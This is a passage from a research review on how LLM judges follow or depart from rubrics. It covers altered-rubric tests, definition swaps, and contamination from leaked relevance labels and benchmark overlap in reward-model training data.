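### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

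Removal tests keep the text and delete the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, training a classifier to predict a judge's verdict from the wording of a rubric criterion alone. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. Four models answered the conversations, and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer met each criterion.

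The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "met" and on "not met") was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Always giving the more common verdict would score 0.50. The classifier also beat chance on criteria for research reports. Criteria that the judge marked as not met were longer on average and used words such as "fail" and "not" more frequently.

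Bagaria and colleagues see a possible sign that the rubric's wording influences the judge independently of the answer, but a perfect judge could produce the same result. A criterion that requires an exact drug dose is hard to meet, and one that describes a rare mistake will seldom apply. A classifier can therefore learn which criteria usually fail without learning anything about the judge's faults. The study did not train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts, which would have shown how predictable the criteria are when people apply them.

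The researchers recognised this problem and ran a more direct test. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both verdicts right for only 37.7% of the pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4% of pairs and reversed the verdicts in the other 17.8%. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers checked them by hand. Still, the result suggests that the judge often fails to apply the criterion to the answer.

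This probably reflects the weakness of a small model more than contamination. Qwen2.5 is older than HealthBench, so the judge cannot have memorised these criteria. A judge can evidently depart from its rubric without having memorised a different one, so researchers should not assume that memorisation caused such a departure.

### The same agreement with different scores

Another weakness of the removal test is that a judge's scores can change when the rubric is removed even if its agreement with people stays the same.

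In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's second task, the longest prompt made the judges stricter than the shortest did, but not noticeably more accurate. The judges compared 600 answers to difficult exam questions with the correct answers. Their average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors consisted of accepting a wrong answer, but with the longest this fell to 52.4%. On 600 answers, that is a fall from about 17 wrongly accepted answers to about 11, out of 21 errors. The researchers settled most of the correct verdicts by a vote among the judges, so the accuracy figures are less certain than the change in strictness.

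Checklists can leave a judge even less room to apply its own standard. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Haiku and Opus judges applied the same versions of a checklist and reached the same verdict on 98.6% to 99.5% of reports. Switching versions changed the results in nearly the same way under every judge. The judges all come from Anthropic and may share prior learning, but that cannot explain why their verdicts changed with the checklist.

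Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with the meaning of the instructions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that judges give different scores when researchers renumber the levels of a rubric but keep their descriptions. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies how the verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. A change in scores after an edit to the instructions is therefore weak evidence that the judge understood the edit.

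In Han and Kim's experiment, clearer rubrics brought judges closer to one another but not to human experts. The researchers split the guidelines of SummEval, HealthBench and the dialogue dataset USR into 75 smaller criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the 23 most disputed criteria after seeing the judges' explanations but no human labels. As a control, it rewrote 23 other criteria in the same way.

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges (alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646, compared with 0.572 with the control edits. The judges' scores therefore depended on the wording of particular criteria, which would be hard to explain if the judges had ignored the prompt and applied a memorised SummEval guideline. But the rank correlation with expert ratings went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change well within the margin of error, and was 0.516 with the control edits. On HealthBench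 and USR, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with experts changed enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

Han and Kim suggest that when a criterion has several possible readings, the rewriting model may choose one that is clear and consistent but different from the annotators'. The judges then agree on the wrong reading. Disagreement among judges can show where a rubric is ambiguous, but resolving the ambiguity takes some human labels or the annotators' original instructions. They also note that SummEval may be in the judges' training data, which could have raised the judges' agreement with the experts under every version of the rubric.

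## Which prevails when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned?

Removing the rubric shows how well a judge scores without it, but not what the judge relies on instead. The prompt, the published guideline and common sense lead to the same label on most items, so a researcher can tell which one the judge follows only on items where they lead to different labels. This requires changing a rule in the prompt and testing the judge on items whose label changes under the new rule.

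### The altered-rubric test

TREC's passage scale gives a 2, which counts as relevant, to a passage whose answer is buried in other material. A researcher could alter this rule in the prompt so that a passage is relevant only if its first sentence answers the query. Suppose the query asks whether goldfish keep growing, and a passage about fish tanks says that they do only in its last line. The passage is relevant under the published rule but not under the altered one, so a judge that marks it relevant has not followed the prompt.

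A full test has five steps:

1. Pick a public rule that the judge has probably learned and change one condition in it. The new version should not match an older edition of the guideline, because the judge may have memorised that too.
2. Collect new items on which the two rules give different labels, and some on which they agree.
3. Have people label the items by the altered rule.
4. Remove anything else in the prompt that reflects the old rule, such as labelled examples.
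5. Repeat the test with an invented guideline of similar difficulty that nobody has published.

The items where the rules agree show whether the new wording has simply made the judge stricter about everything. The invented guideline shows how often the judge misapplies a rule it cannot have memorised.

People have to decide the correct labels, because another model might have learned the old rule too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a procedure for editing the texts being judged that would also suit edits to a rubric. One family of models writes the edit, a second checks it and a third acts as the judge. Human annotators, who don't know which version is the edit, decide whether the correct verdict should change. The study keeps an item for this purpose only if their agreement reaches 0.75.

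An altered-rubric test has to count how many labels match the new rule rather than how many changed, because labels can change even when the definitions stay the same. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a codebook for classifying political events, then reversed the order of its entries without changing the definitions. This changed 21.2% of the labels, but accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.5%.

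### A worked example

Suppose a judge receives 30 documents that are relevant under the published rule but not under the altered one, and marks 12 of them relevant. Memory of the published rule may not explain all 12 errors, because the judge also makes mistakes with unfamiliar rules. In this example, it wrongly marks 5 of 30 comparable documents as relevant under the invented guideline.

Let w be the share of cases in which memory governs the label. In those cases the judge marks the document relevant. In the rest it tries to follow the prompt, and errs as often as it did on the invented guideline:

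12/30 = w + (1 − w) × 5/30

w = (12/30 − 5/30) / (1 − 5/30) = 0.28

By this estimate, memory accounts for about 8.4 of the 12 wrong labels and ordinary mistakes for the other 3.6.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Each label comes either from memory or from the prompt, never from a mixture of the two.
- Memory always produces the published label. If it did so only 90% of the time, w would be 0.32.
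- The altered rule and the invented one are equally hard to apply. If the judge would have misapplied the altered rule to 8 of the 30 documents even without any memory of the original, w would fall to 0.18.
- The judge's everyday idea of relevance pulls equally hard against both rules. Otherwise w also includes the influence of that idea.

Thirty documents are also too few for a precise answer. The 95% interval for w runs from about 0.04 to 0.52. With 300 documents in each test and the same error rates, it would narrow to about 0.20 to 0.36. The estimate applies only to documents on which the two rules disagree. If such documents made up 5% of a collection, memory would change about 1.4% of the collection's labels.

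### Definitions under the wrong labels

As a shortcut, most published tests keep the definitions unchanged but attach each one to a different label. Researchers can then work out the correct answers from the existing human labels.

Mishra and colleagues rearranged which definition appeared under which label for three datasets: news reports of US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. If the definition of a rally appears under the name "march", for example, a report of a rally should be labelled "march". They tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 documents from each dataset under ten rearrangements. The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind.

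| Texts | Label with the matching definition | Original label | Another label | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Political violence | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Manifesto sentences | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

Random labels would match the new definitions about 12.5%, 8% and 2% of the time, so Mistral-7B hardly followed them. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better on a sample of 200 documents from each dataset. It followed the new definitions in 24.5% of cases on both sets of news reports but never on the manifestos, and it kept the original label in 45% to 57% of cases.

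These results are weak evidence of memorised codebooks. A model that has never seen the protest codebook will still have learned what "rally" means in English, and that alone could produce the original label. People might also struggle with a codebook that calls rallies marches, but neither this study nor the one by He and colleagues gave human coders the same task. A large share of the answers match neither mapping, which looks more like general error than reliance on the old mapping.

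He and colleagues also swapped definitions, and their four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, reached an F1 of only 0.06 to 0.19. The instructions and some examples still used the original names, so the prompt contradicted itself, and the researchers warn against attributing the low scores to the labels' familiar meanings. In another test they replaced the names with neutral codes such as LABEL_1. The models then scored 0.57 with short definitions and 0.15 with labelled examples but no full definitions. Small models can evidently use a definition when its label has no competing meaning. Neutral codes would also be useful in an altered-rubric test, since comparing them with the familiar names would show how much the names trigger the old rule.

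Labelled examples had more influence than definitions. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition but added similar examples with their original labels, Mistral-7B scored about 0.02 on the new mapping. Relabelling the same examples to match the new definitions raised the score to between 0.49 and 0.70. The model could therefore abandon the original mapping, but it may have done so by copying labels from the examples. Under the original labels, on two of the datasets, taking the most common label among the retrieved examples achieved 74% to 93% of the gain from adding them.

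Fine-tuning on the original human labels made Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B more likely to give the original label when the prompt swapped the definitions. The increase ranged from 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points across the three datasets. Both models also became more accurate under the original codebook. Someone who tunes a judge on one edition of a guideline and later prompts it with a revised edition could easily miss this problem, because ordinary accuracy tests would show only the improvement.

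A judge may also refuse to choose between the prompt and what it has learned. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave four models plainly wrong definitions, such as defining a contradiction as something that must be true. GPT-4 pointed out the inconsistency and declined to answer. On a hate speech dataset it did answer, and its correlation with the human labels fell only from 0.44 with correct definitions to 0.31 with incorrect ones, which suggests that it partly ignored the incorrect definitions. Llama 3 was more easily misled on sentence pairs, where the false definition of a contradiction reduced its correlation from 0.36 to 0.08. An altered-rubric test should count refusals separately, since a judge that points out a conflict has neither followed the prompt nor silently applied the old rule.

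Models also learn meanings for numbers. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the numbering of score levels, so that a low number meant a good answer, and converted the scores back afterwards. To allow for ordinary variation, it compared the result with a second run of the same judge on the normal scale. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the scale reduced consistency at least as much as rerunning the judge did, and no judge was fully immune. Gemma 4 31B, a recent model, had the largest deficits of the open-weight judges. The habit of treating high numbers as good is too general to come from any one guideline, but it still competes with explicit instructions.

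### Toxicity by someone else's definition

The conflict arises more naturally in research on toxic language, because projects define it differently. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five main datasets of tweets, game chat, news comments and forum posts. Their account for general readers, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example "you are awful at this". In an online game, the remark might count as toxic because it insults another player, but it may not be hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group.

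They first asked whether a model does better when its own idea of toxicity resembles the dataset's definition. They had each model describe the concept in its own words, then used embeddings to measure the description's similarity to the official definition, which they call definition-specific familiarity. They also added a sixth dataset, so the nine models gave 54 pairs of model and dataset.

Some datasets are easier than others for every model, so the researchers removed the differences between datasets before calculating the correlation between familiarity and accuracy. The partial correlation was +0.41 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62), so familiarity accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Familiarity was also associated with accuracy when the prompt contained the definition, examples or both.

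They compared this with memorisation of the texts, which they tested by giving a model the first 40% of each text to continue. They scored the continuation against the original on three measures: shared word sequences, similarity of individual words in context, and similarity of overall meaning. After the same correction for datasets, the correlations with accuracy were all negative, at −0.19, −0.15 and −0.16 respectively.

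This doesn't rule out a benefit from contamination. On the word-sequence measure, where 1 means identical, the average score was at most 0.084 on any of the five main datasets, so the models seem to have reproduced very little. There may have been too little memorisation to help. Like Sunkavalli's audit, the test covered only the texts, not the labels or guidelines.

The researchers also tested whether a better prompt corrects mistakes. They began with a prompt that only named the task, then added definitions, examples or both. Overall, the additions corrected 34.8% of the initial errors. This average appears to include prompts with definitions borrowed from other datasets, so it does not measure only the effect of better instructions.

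Models also stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Prompts corrected 51.8% of errors where the initial confidence was between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% where it was above 90. Repeated attempts did not help much. In a separate test with six models, the researchers first added examples, then the correct definition, then a request to reconsider. By the end, the models had corrected 18.7% of their errors overall and 8.5% of those made with high confidence.

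Adding the correct definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0% and changed 11.3% of the labels. With only two possible labels, each change either fixed a mistake or introduced one, so the 1.7-point gain means that the definition corrected about 6.5% of the labels and made about 4.8% wrong. The definition affected the models' labels, but the new errors offset most of the corrections.

Finally, Casanova and colleagues gave the models definitions from the wrong datasets. A narrow definition of hate speech from a Twitter dataset lowered the rate of positive labels by 12.1 percentage points, and a broad definition of toxicity in games raised it by 13.1 points. Accuracy against the original labels was between 76.4% and 82.6%, compared with 82.0% for the correct definition. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so a researcher could not have used it to detect that the definition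 was wrong for the data. A judge has no information about which definition the researcher meant to use, and its confidence probably reflects certainty about the label given the prompt.

A definition can make a model stricter or more lenient overall without correcting its label for a particular text it has misclassified. This may explain why definitions changed the labelling rate so much while most initial errors survived. Some of the surviving errors may be mistakes in the human labels, because a confident answer that disagrees with a wrong human label also counts as an error.

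The experiment cannot show how completely the models followed the borrowed definitions, because nobody relabelled the texts using those definitions. On average, the models complied almost fully if strictly applying the Twitter definition would have lowered the rate by 12 points, but only halfway if it would have lowered the rate by 25.

The link between familiarity and accuracy is only a correlation, and a model that describes concepts well might label more accurately for other reasons. Nearly all the evidence concerns toxicity, where safety training may make models unusually resistant to correction. In a smaller check on irony and subjectivity, examples corrected 45.0% of initial errors, and the correlation with familiarity was +0.34 over 18 pairs. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, are much less capable than those of late 2026.

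### Remembered guideline or general idea?

Definition-specific familiarity doesn't show whether a model remembers a guideline or has internalised the concept. The researchers asked models to describe a concept, not to recall a particular dataset's definition, so a description that closely matches the published definition might come from that definition or from thousands of other texts about toxicity.

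One result weakly suggests that the models weren't reciting guidelines. The Jigsaw forum dataset's definition, which describes a rude comment likely to make someone leave a discussion, is well known from an automated moderation tool. Yet of the five main datasets' definitions, it had the lowest average similarity to the models' own descriptions, at 0.458. The Twitter hate speech definition had the highest, at 0.804. The Jigsaw definition is only one sentence long, though, which may have lowered its score.

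An altered-rubric test can separate the two if the researcher alters the right rule. The goldfish query gives an example of each case.

| Passage | Published rule | Everyday idea | Altered rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on tanks, with the answer in the last line | Relevant | Relevant | Not relevant, because the first sentence must answer the query |
| Advice on tanks, with no answer | Not relevant | Relevant | Relevant, because anything useful to a goldfish owner counts |

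If a judge marks the first passage relevant, it could be following either TREC's scale or its everyday idea of relevance. The second passage is a better test because both the prompt and the everyday idea make it relevant, so a judge that repeatedly marks such passages as not relevant is probably applying TREC's rule. The invented guideline would show whether the judge is merely strict in general. The researcher should also check that the everyday idea does make the second passage relevant, by asking people who have never read TREC's instructions whether they would call it relevant.

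A platform's policy changes can provide realistic tests of whether a judge follows the prompt or what it has learned. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a content moderation dataset of 50,000 notes, 10,000 of which have a different label after a policy change. The study uses them to evaluate a system that looks up earlier cases. A researcher could instead give an ordinary judge the new policy and count how many of the 10,000 notes still get their old label. This would test memory only if the old policy was public before the judge's training cutoff.

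Nobody seems to have run tests of this kind on the leading models of 2026. The definition swaps used open models from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges may well follow the prompt more closely, since the Haiku and Opus judges in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* changed their verdicts when the checklist changed, but that experiment did not measure whether a memorised guideline would have interfered. The planted-document experiments show that training text can influence later behaviour, but not how often it would override a clear instruction that contradicts it.

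### When a judge cannot apply the criterion

A judge can ignore an altered rule because it lacks the ability to apply it. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with 3,486 cases. In each case, a judge decides whether a model's answer meets one requirement of the user's instruction. Each requirement is specific to its instruction, so there is seldom a competing published rule for the judge to remember.

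Pan and colleagues divided the cases into an easy and a hard subset. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy subset but only 56.0% on the hard one, where guessing would give 50%. On the hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and OpenAI's o3 84.8%.

Models also produced the reference labels. The easy subset contains cases on which four judges agreed after considering each requirement separately. The hard subset contains cases on which they still disagreed, but on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed after reading the judges' explanations. This gives o3 an advantage, because it helped set the labels. When people checked 160 cases from both subsets, they agreed with 85.0% of the labels (kappa 0.702), so some judgements marked wrong must be right. Even so, the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro is too wide for label errors alone to explain.

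In the worked example, a judge with GPT-4o's error rate on the hard subset would mislabel about 13 of the 30 documents under the invented guideline. Its 12 wrong labels under the altered rule would then be no evidence of memory, since inability could explain them.

Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of medical criteria from HealthBench while leaving the conversation and answer unchanged, so the verdict should have reversed too. Their small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama. As in their test with changed answers, memorised criteria cannot be the cause, because the judge is older than HealthBench. The judge's general idea of good medical advice may have contributed, because a reversed criterion can reward an answer that most people would consider bad.

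A scale with several labels helps researchers tell whether a model's mistakes come from a remembered rule or from confusion. Mistakes from a remembered rule should cluster on the label it prescribes, while those from confusion should be more scattered. With only two labels, every mistake on a disputed item matches the old rule, so researchers depend entirely on the invented guideline to tell the two causes apart.

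Both explanations can also apply to the same judge. It may follow a new rule when the rule is simple but apply the familiar one when the new rule is difficult. In that case w depends on the difficulty of the new rule, and a researcher should estimate it separately for simple and difficult rules.

### Literal reading and unwritten conventions

A judge can also follow the written rule exactly and still disagree with the human labels if the labellers shared unwritten conventions. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook for classifying how politicians talk about the results of European summits. The original coders trained together over several rounds and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who worked from the released codebook reached only about 0.43. A model given the same codebook also lacks the original coders' training, so its disagreement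 with their labels is poor evidence that it has learned a different rule.

To find the cause of a recurring error, Tai and Li read five to ten of the affected documents and compare them with the written rule. If the rule clearly supports the human label, the model made a mistake, and if it supports the model's label, the human label is doubtful. If the rule is unclear, they revise it where the existing definition allows, but leave the case alone if that would require a new substantive decision. Their revisions of two codebooks reduced the targeted errors on held-out documents. The same check would be useful after an altered-rubric test, before anyone attributes the judge's wrong labels to memory.

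Sometimes there is no released text to compare with. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated a set of earlier studies, most of which had not published their codebooks, so the researchers had to reconstruct the rules from the articles with help from GPT-5.5.

Current judges differ from human raters in a way that could come from unwritten conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human raters. On essays by learners of English, 36.3% of human ratings were at the top two of five levels, but none of the judges gave these levels more than 4.2% of the time. The judges matched the human rating in 14% to 30% of cases, whereas individual raters matched the average of the others in 51.4%.

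The top level of the grammar scale describes the writing as native-like. A judge that takes this literally would rarely give it to a learner, but raters who see only learners' essays may use it for the best of them. A judge could also score too low by applying a standard learned from English prose in general. Both explanations predict that judges from different companies will make similar mistakes, as they did. The wording doesn't force a judge to give low scores, since Perplexity's Decider had the same rubric text and matched the human ratings in 51.0% of cases. The study doesn't explain Decider's result.

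A rubric may also leave the result undecided, for example when one answer is safer, another is more concise, and the rubric asks for both qualities without ranking them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six open-weight judges on 1,345 such conflicts. All six handled the control cases, where the rubric did determine the result, but picked a winner without support from the rubric in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. They tended to choose the answer that was better on more criteria, although the rubric contained no such rule. In a test with full answers, GPT-6.1 Sol still failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of conflicts. Learned preferences can fill such gaps without contradicting anything in the prompt, so an altered-rubric test must use items that the new rule clearly decides.

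*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* proposes giving the rubric to untrained human readers as well. If these readers rated the learners' essays as low as the judges did, the original raters' unwritten conventions would be the likely cause of the gap between their scores and the judges'. If the readers agreed with the original raters instead, something the judges had learned in training would be a better explanation.

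## Do leaked labels make judges look closer to people than they are?

If a judge memorised some of the human labels that researchers use to validate it, part of its agreement with people comes from recall. A researcher comparing several judges may then pick one that memorised more labels over one that is better at judging new examples.

A simple model shows how much recall can add. Suppose a judge recalls the right label for a share m of the items and assesses the rest normally. If recall does not change how often it uses each label, then:

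observed κ = m + (1 − m) × κ without recall

Recalling a fifth of the labels would raise a judge's kappa from 0.50 to 0.60. On new material, its kappa would fall back to 0.50.

Most of the evidence on leaked labels comes from document search, where researchers have reused the same public labels for decades.

### Topics, pools and relevance judgements

A search test collection consists of documents, topics and relevance judgements. A topic describes what someone wants to find out. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, give the example of a TREC topic with the query "hubble telescope achievements". Its narrative, a note on what counts as relevant, limits these to scientific achievements, so a document that only discusses the telescope's faults and repairs is not relevant.

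Nobody can read every document for every topic, so the organisers gather the top results from all the participating search systems into a pool, and assessors judge only the documents in the pool. According to Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, the main task at TREC-8 in 1999 had 50 topics, 129 systems and a pool of more than 86,000 documents. Judging the pool took assessors over 700 hours and cost about 15,000 US dollars. Soboroff, in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, says a typical TREC task takes six contractors two to four weeks.

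Researchers testing a judge tend to reuse an old collection because its judgements are free and public. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), which tested judges on TREC's Deep Learning collections, acknowledges that the models may have seen this material, which could inflate the results.

### An old collection and a new one

In early 2023, Faggioli and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with TREC's assessors on two collections, TREC-8 and the 2021 Deep Learning passage collection. They chose the second partly because it came out in the second half of 2021, after GPT-3.5's training data ended in June. The model could therefore have trained on the TREC-8 judgements but not on the 2021 ones.

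The TREC-8 prompt describes the model as an expert assessor and introduces the definition of relevance with "Remember that the TREC relevance condition states". Under that condition, a relevant document is on-topic and of potential value to the user. Because the prompt includes the rule, a model could follow it without recalling anything from training. The wording also differs from the TREC rule about writing a report, so a model that recalled the official rule would have had two slightly different versions to work from. Faggioli and colleagues were not testing for guideline contamination, and the prompt is not evidence of whether there was any.

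| Test of GPT-3.5 | Items | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-8, half relevant and half not | 1,000 documents | 0.38 |
| Deep Learning 2021, equal numbers of each grade | 400 passages | 0.40 |
| Deep Learning 2021, the whole pool | 10,828 passages | 0.26 |

GPT-3.5 did slightly worse on TREC-8 than on the new sample, although one would expect it to do better if it had memorised many of the TREC-8 labels. It also marked as relevant only 47% of the TREC-8 documents that the assessors had found relevant, so it was clearly not reproducing their labels. YouChat, a chatbot built into a search engine, had a kappa of 0.07 on TREC-8 and 0.49 on the 2021 passages.

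This comparison is only suggestive, because the collections differ in much more than age. TREC-8 has detailed topics and long documents, and the prompt included only part of each document. The 2021 collection has plain questions and short passages, and its prompt was a single instruction that didn't define relevance. If the older task is harder, the difficulty could have hidden a benefit from memorised labels.

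The samples are also too small to detect a modest effect. Sampling error alone gives the difference between 0.38 and 0.40 a margin of about 0.11 either way. If GPT-3.5 had recalled a tenth of the TREC-8 labels, its kappa without them would have been about 0.31 instead of 0.38, a difference this test could not reliably have detected.

The drop to 0.26 on the whole 2021 pool shows how much the method matters. The model and the collection were the same, but the new prompt contained five graded examples and asked for one of four grades. Faggioli and colleagues then reduced the grades to relevant and not relevant by TREC's convention, which counts a 1 as not relevant. If a 1 counts as relevant for both the assessors and GPT-3.5, kappa calculated from their published counts rises to about 0.42. That change of 0.16 has nothing to do with memorised labels, and it is eight times the difference between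 the old collection and the new sample.

### Microsoft's check for memorised labels

Thomas and colleagues describe how Microsoft uses GPT-4 to label results for its search engine, Bing. To validate the method publicly, they used Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004 with 250 topics. They report that in early testing the model could not reproduce the collection's documents or judgements "with any accuracy above chance".

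This is useful evidence against extensive memorisation, but they give it in one sentence, without the number of items or the prompts they tried.

They then had the model label 3,000 documents, 1,000 from each relevance grade, using 32 versions of the prompt. Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. They also calculated a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors in an earlier study of TREC documents. A judge that agrees with the original assessors more than other trained people do might be using memorised labels. By the formula above, recalling a quarter of the labels would raise kappa from 0.52 to 0.64. However, the human figure comes from a different set of documents, so the comparison can suggest memorisation but not establish it.

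Asking the model to rate topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Rewording the best prompt in 42 ways produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72. This sensitivity suggests that the model wasn't mostly recalling stored labels, since recall would probably vary less with the prompt, although wording can affect recall too.

Half of the prompts told the model that it was a "search quality rater", a phrase from Google's rating manual. Thomas and colleagues included the phrase as shorthand for the manual and public discussion of it, but it lowered kappa by 0.04 on average. Referring to a well-known guideline evidently did not help here, perhaps because Google's rules differ from TREC's.

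Adding the topic's narrative raised kappa by only 0.06. Thomas and colleagues wonder whether the model's background knowledge, "especially on public data like this", made the narrative largely redundant. They did not test this, but a researcher could do so by changing the narrative to say that documents about the Hubble telescope's repairs count as relevant, then checking whether the judge still rejects them.

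Microsoft's results at Bing are better evidence that the judge does not depend on leaked labels. Microsoft collects labels from people who judge the results of their own searches, and these labels are private, so web crawlers could not have collected them. At the time, it had about 2.5 million pairs, each with a better and a worse result. On these pairs, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, while Microsoft's employees were 24% more accurate and its best crowd workers 19%. Memorised TREC judgements cannot explain GPT-4's accuracy, though Microsoft chose its prompt by how well the model agreed with searchers, which may have raised the score somewhat.

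### Measurable contamination in two collections

*The LLM Effect on IR Benchmarks* (Staudinger, Kusa and Hanbury, 2026), a more recent analysis, did find contamination. It reviewed 143 publications with results on Robust04 or on DL20, the passage collection from TREC's 2020 Deep Learning track. It compared scores on nDCG@10, which measures how well a system orders its first ten results. On DL20, recent systems with LLM components scored 8.8% higher than the best system at TREC 2020. On Robust04, scores have risen by about 20% since 2023.

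Staudinger and colleagues then adapted a contamination test to reranking, in which a model puts a list of search results into a better order. They found measurable contamination in both collections. Leaving out the contaminated topics lowered the systems' measured effectiveness, but the confidence intervals were wide, so they could not determine whether the recent gains come from better methods or from memorisation.

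Reranking and judging are different tasks, but both require a model to work out how relevant a text is to a query. A model that has memorised which documents are relevant could use that knowledge in either task. The finding does not contradict the failed recall test on Robust04, because Thomas and colleagues tested one early version of GPT-4 and asked it to reproduce the data rather than rank documents.

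The drop in effectiveness could also occur without memorised labels. Topics that appear often in training data may be easier because the model has read more about their subjects. Removing them would then lower the scores even of a system that had never seen a TREC judgement. A useful control would be to remove the same topics from the results of older systems that don't use language models. If their scores fell equally, the topics were probably easy ones.

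### Rewriting the passages

Yu and colleagues tested four small judges on DL20 and the 2019 collection, and tried to limit the problem by changing the texts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite passages in the active or passive voice, as a summary, and as a longer version. They also used Gemini to check the rewrites, and kept only those it labelled as unchanged in meaning. In a separate test, they added a new sentence to irrelevant passages.

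None of the judges is likely to have seen these versions in training. Yu and colleagues therefore argue that memorised query-passage pairs cannot fully explain the biases they found, such as the way all four judges tended to grade summaries lower than the originals. The researchers accept that a judge might still have learned something about the collection's topics or style.

Rewriting passages protects their findings about bias from memorised labels better than it protects their kappas. They measured bias by comparing each judge's grades for the rewritten and original passages, but calculated agreement with the assessors only on the originals. Memorised labels could therefore still have raised the kappas, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 for binary labels.

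The judges' many errors limit how many labels they can have memorised. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, gave the wrong grade to about 72% of the DL20 passages, so it can have recalled the correct grade for at most about 28%. Larger judges make fewer errors, so they could have memorised more.

Rewritten passages could also test directly for memorised labels. A researcher would calculate the judge's kappa with the assessors on the original passages and on the active or passive versions, which have nearly the same content and length. A lower kappa on the rewritten versions would suggest that the judge had recognised the original wording. The drop could understate the effect of memorisation, because the judge might recognise a paraphrase too. People would also need to confirm that the original grades still apply to the rewritten passages.

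### Overlap between reward models and their benchmarks

Contamination is easier to study in reward models because developers train many of them on public data. A reward model is a judge that usually has no written rubric. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred, until it gives the preferred answers higher scores. They then use its scores to train chat models.

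*RewardBench* (2024) is a widely used test of reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the benchmark measures how often the model scores the better answer higher. Its documentation warns that results may be contaminated if developers trained directly on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two of the benchmark's sources.

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 pairs. RewardBench's maintainers later told them that about 5,000 of their prompts might also be in the benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B had generated these prompts, and the maintainers suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts. If so, test material reached the reward models through synthetic data, but nobody has confirmed the cause of the overlap.

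Liu and colleagues ran the maintainers' script, which looks for shared sequences of 7 to 13 words, on their own data and two other popular datasets.

| Training dataset | Prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

They removed the overlapping pairs from the main source and trained both models again. Their RewardBench scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, removing it should have lowered them.

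The type of contamination probably explains the result, because the matches were only between prompts. Llama had written the training data's answers to those prompts, and another reward model had ranked them. Seeing a question in training does not reveal which of two different answers RewardBench prefers, so the overlap is closer to raw text contamination than to annotation contamination. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs may even have taught preferences that conflict with the benchmark's.

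The improvement of about half a point is too small to interpret. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares the original and cleaned models on six other benchmarks, where the smaller model's scores changed by between −7.1 and +2.2 points and the larger model's by between −0.9 and +3.3. One training run of each version is not enough to separate the effect of the overlap from the ordinary effects of training on different data.

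Developers also build new datasets from old ones, so any overlap can spread. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose training data came from the cleaned Skywork set. It had the highest RewardBench score in that comparison, at 95.0. Its developers would have inherited the overlap if they had started from the original version.

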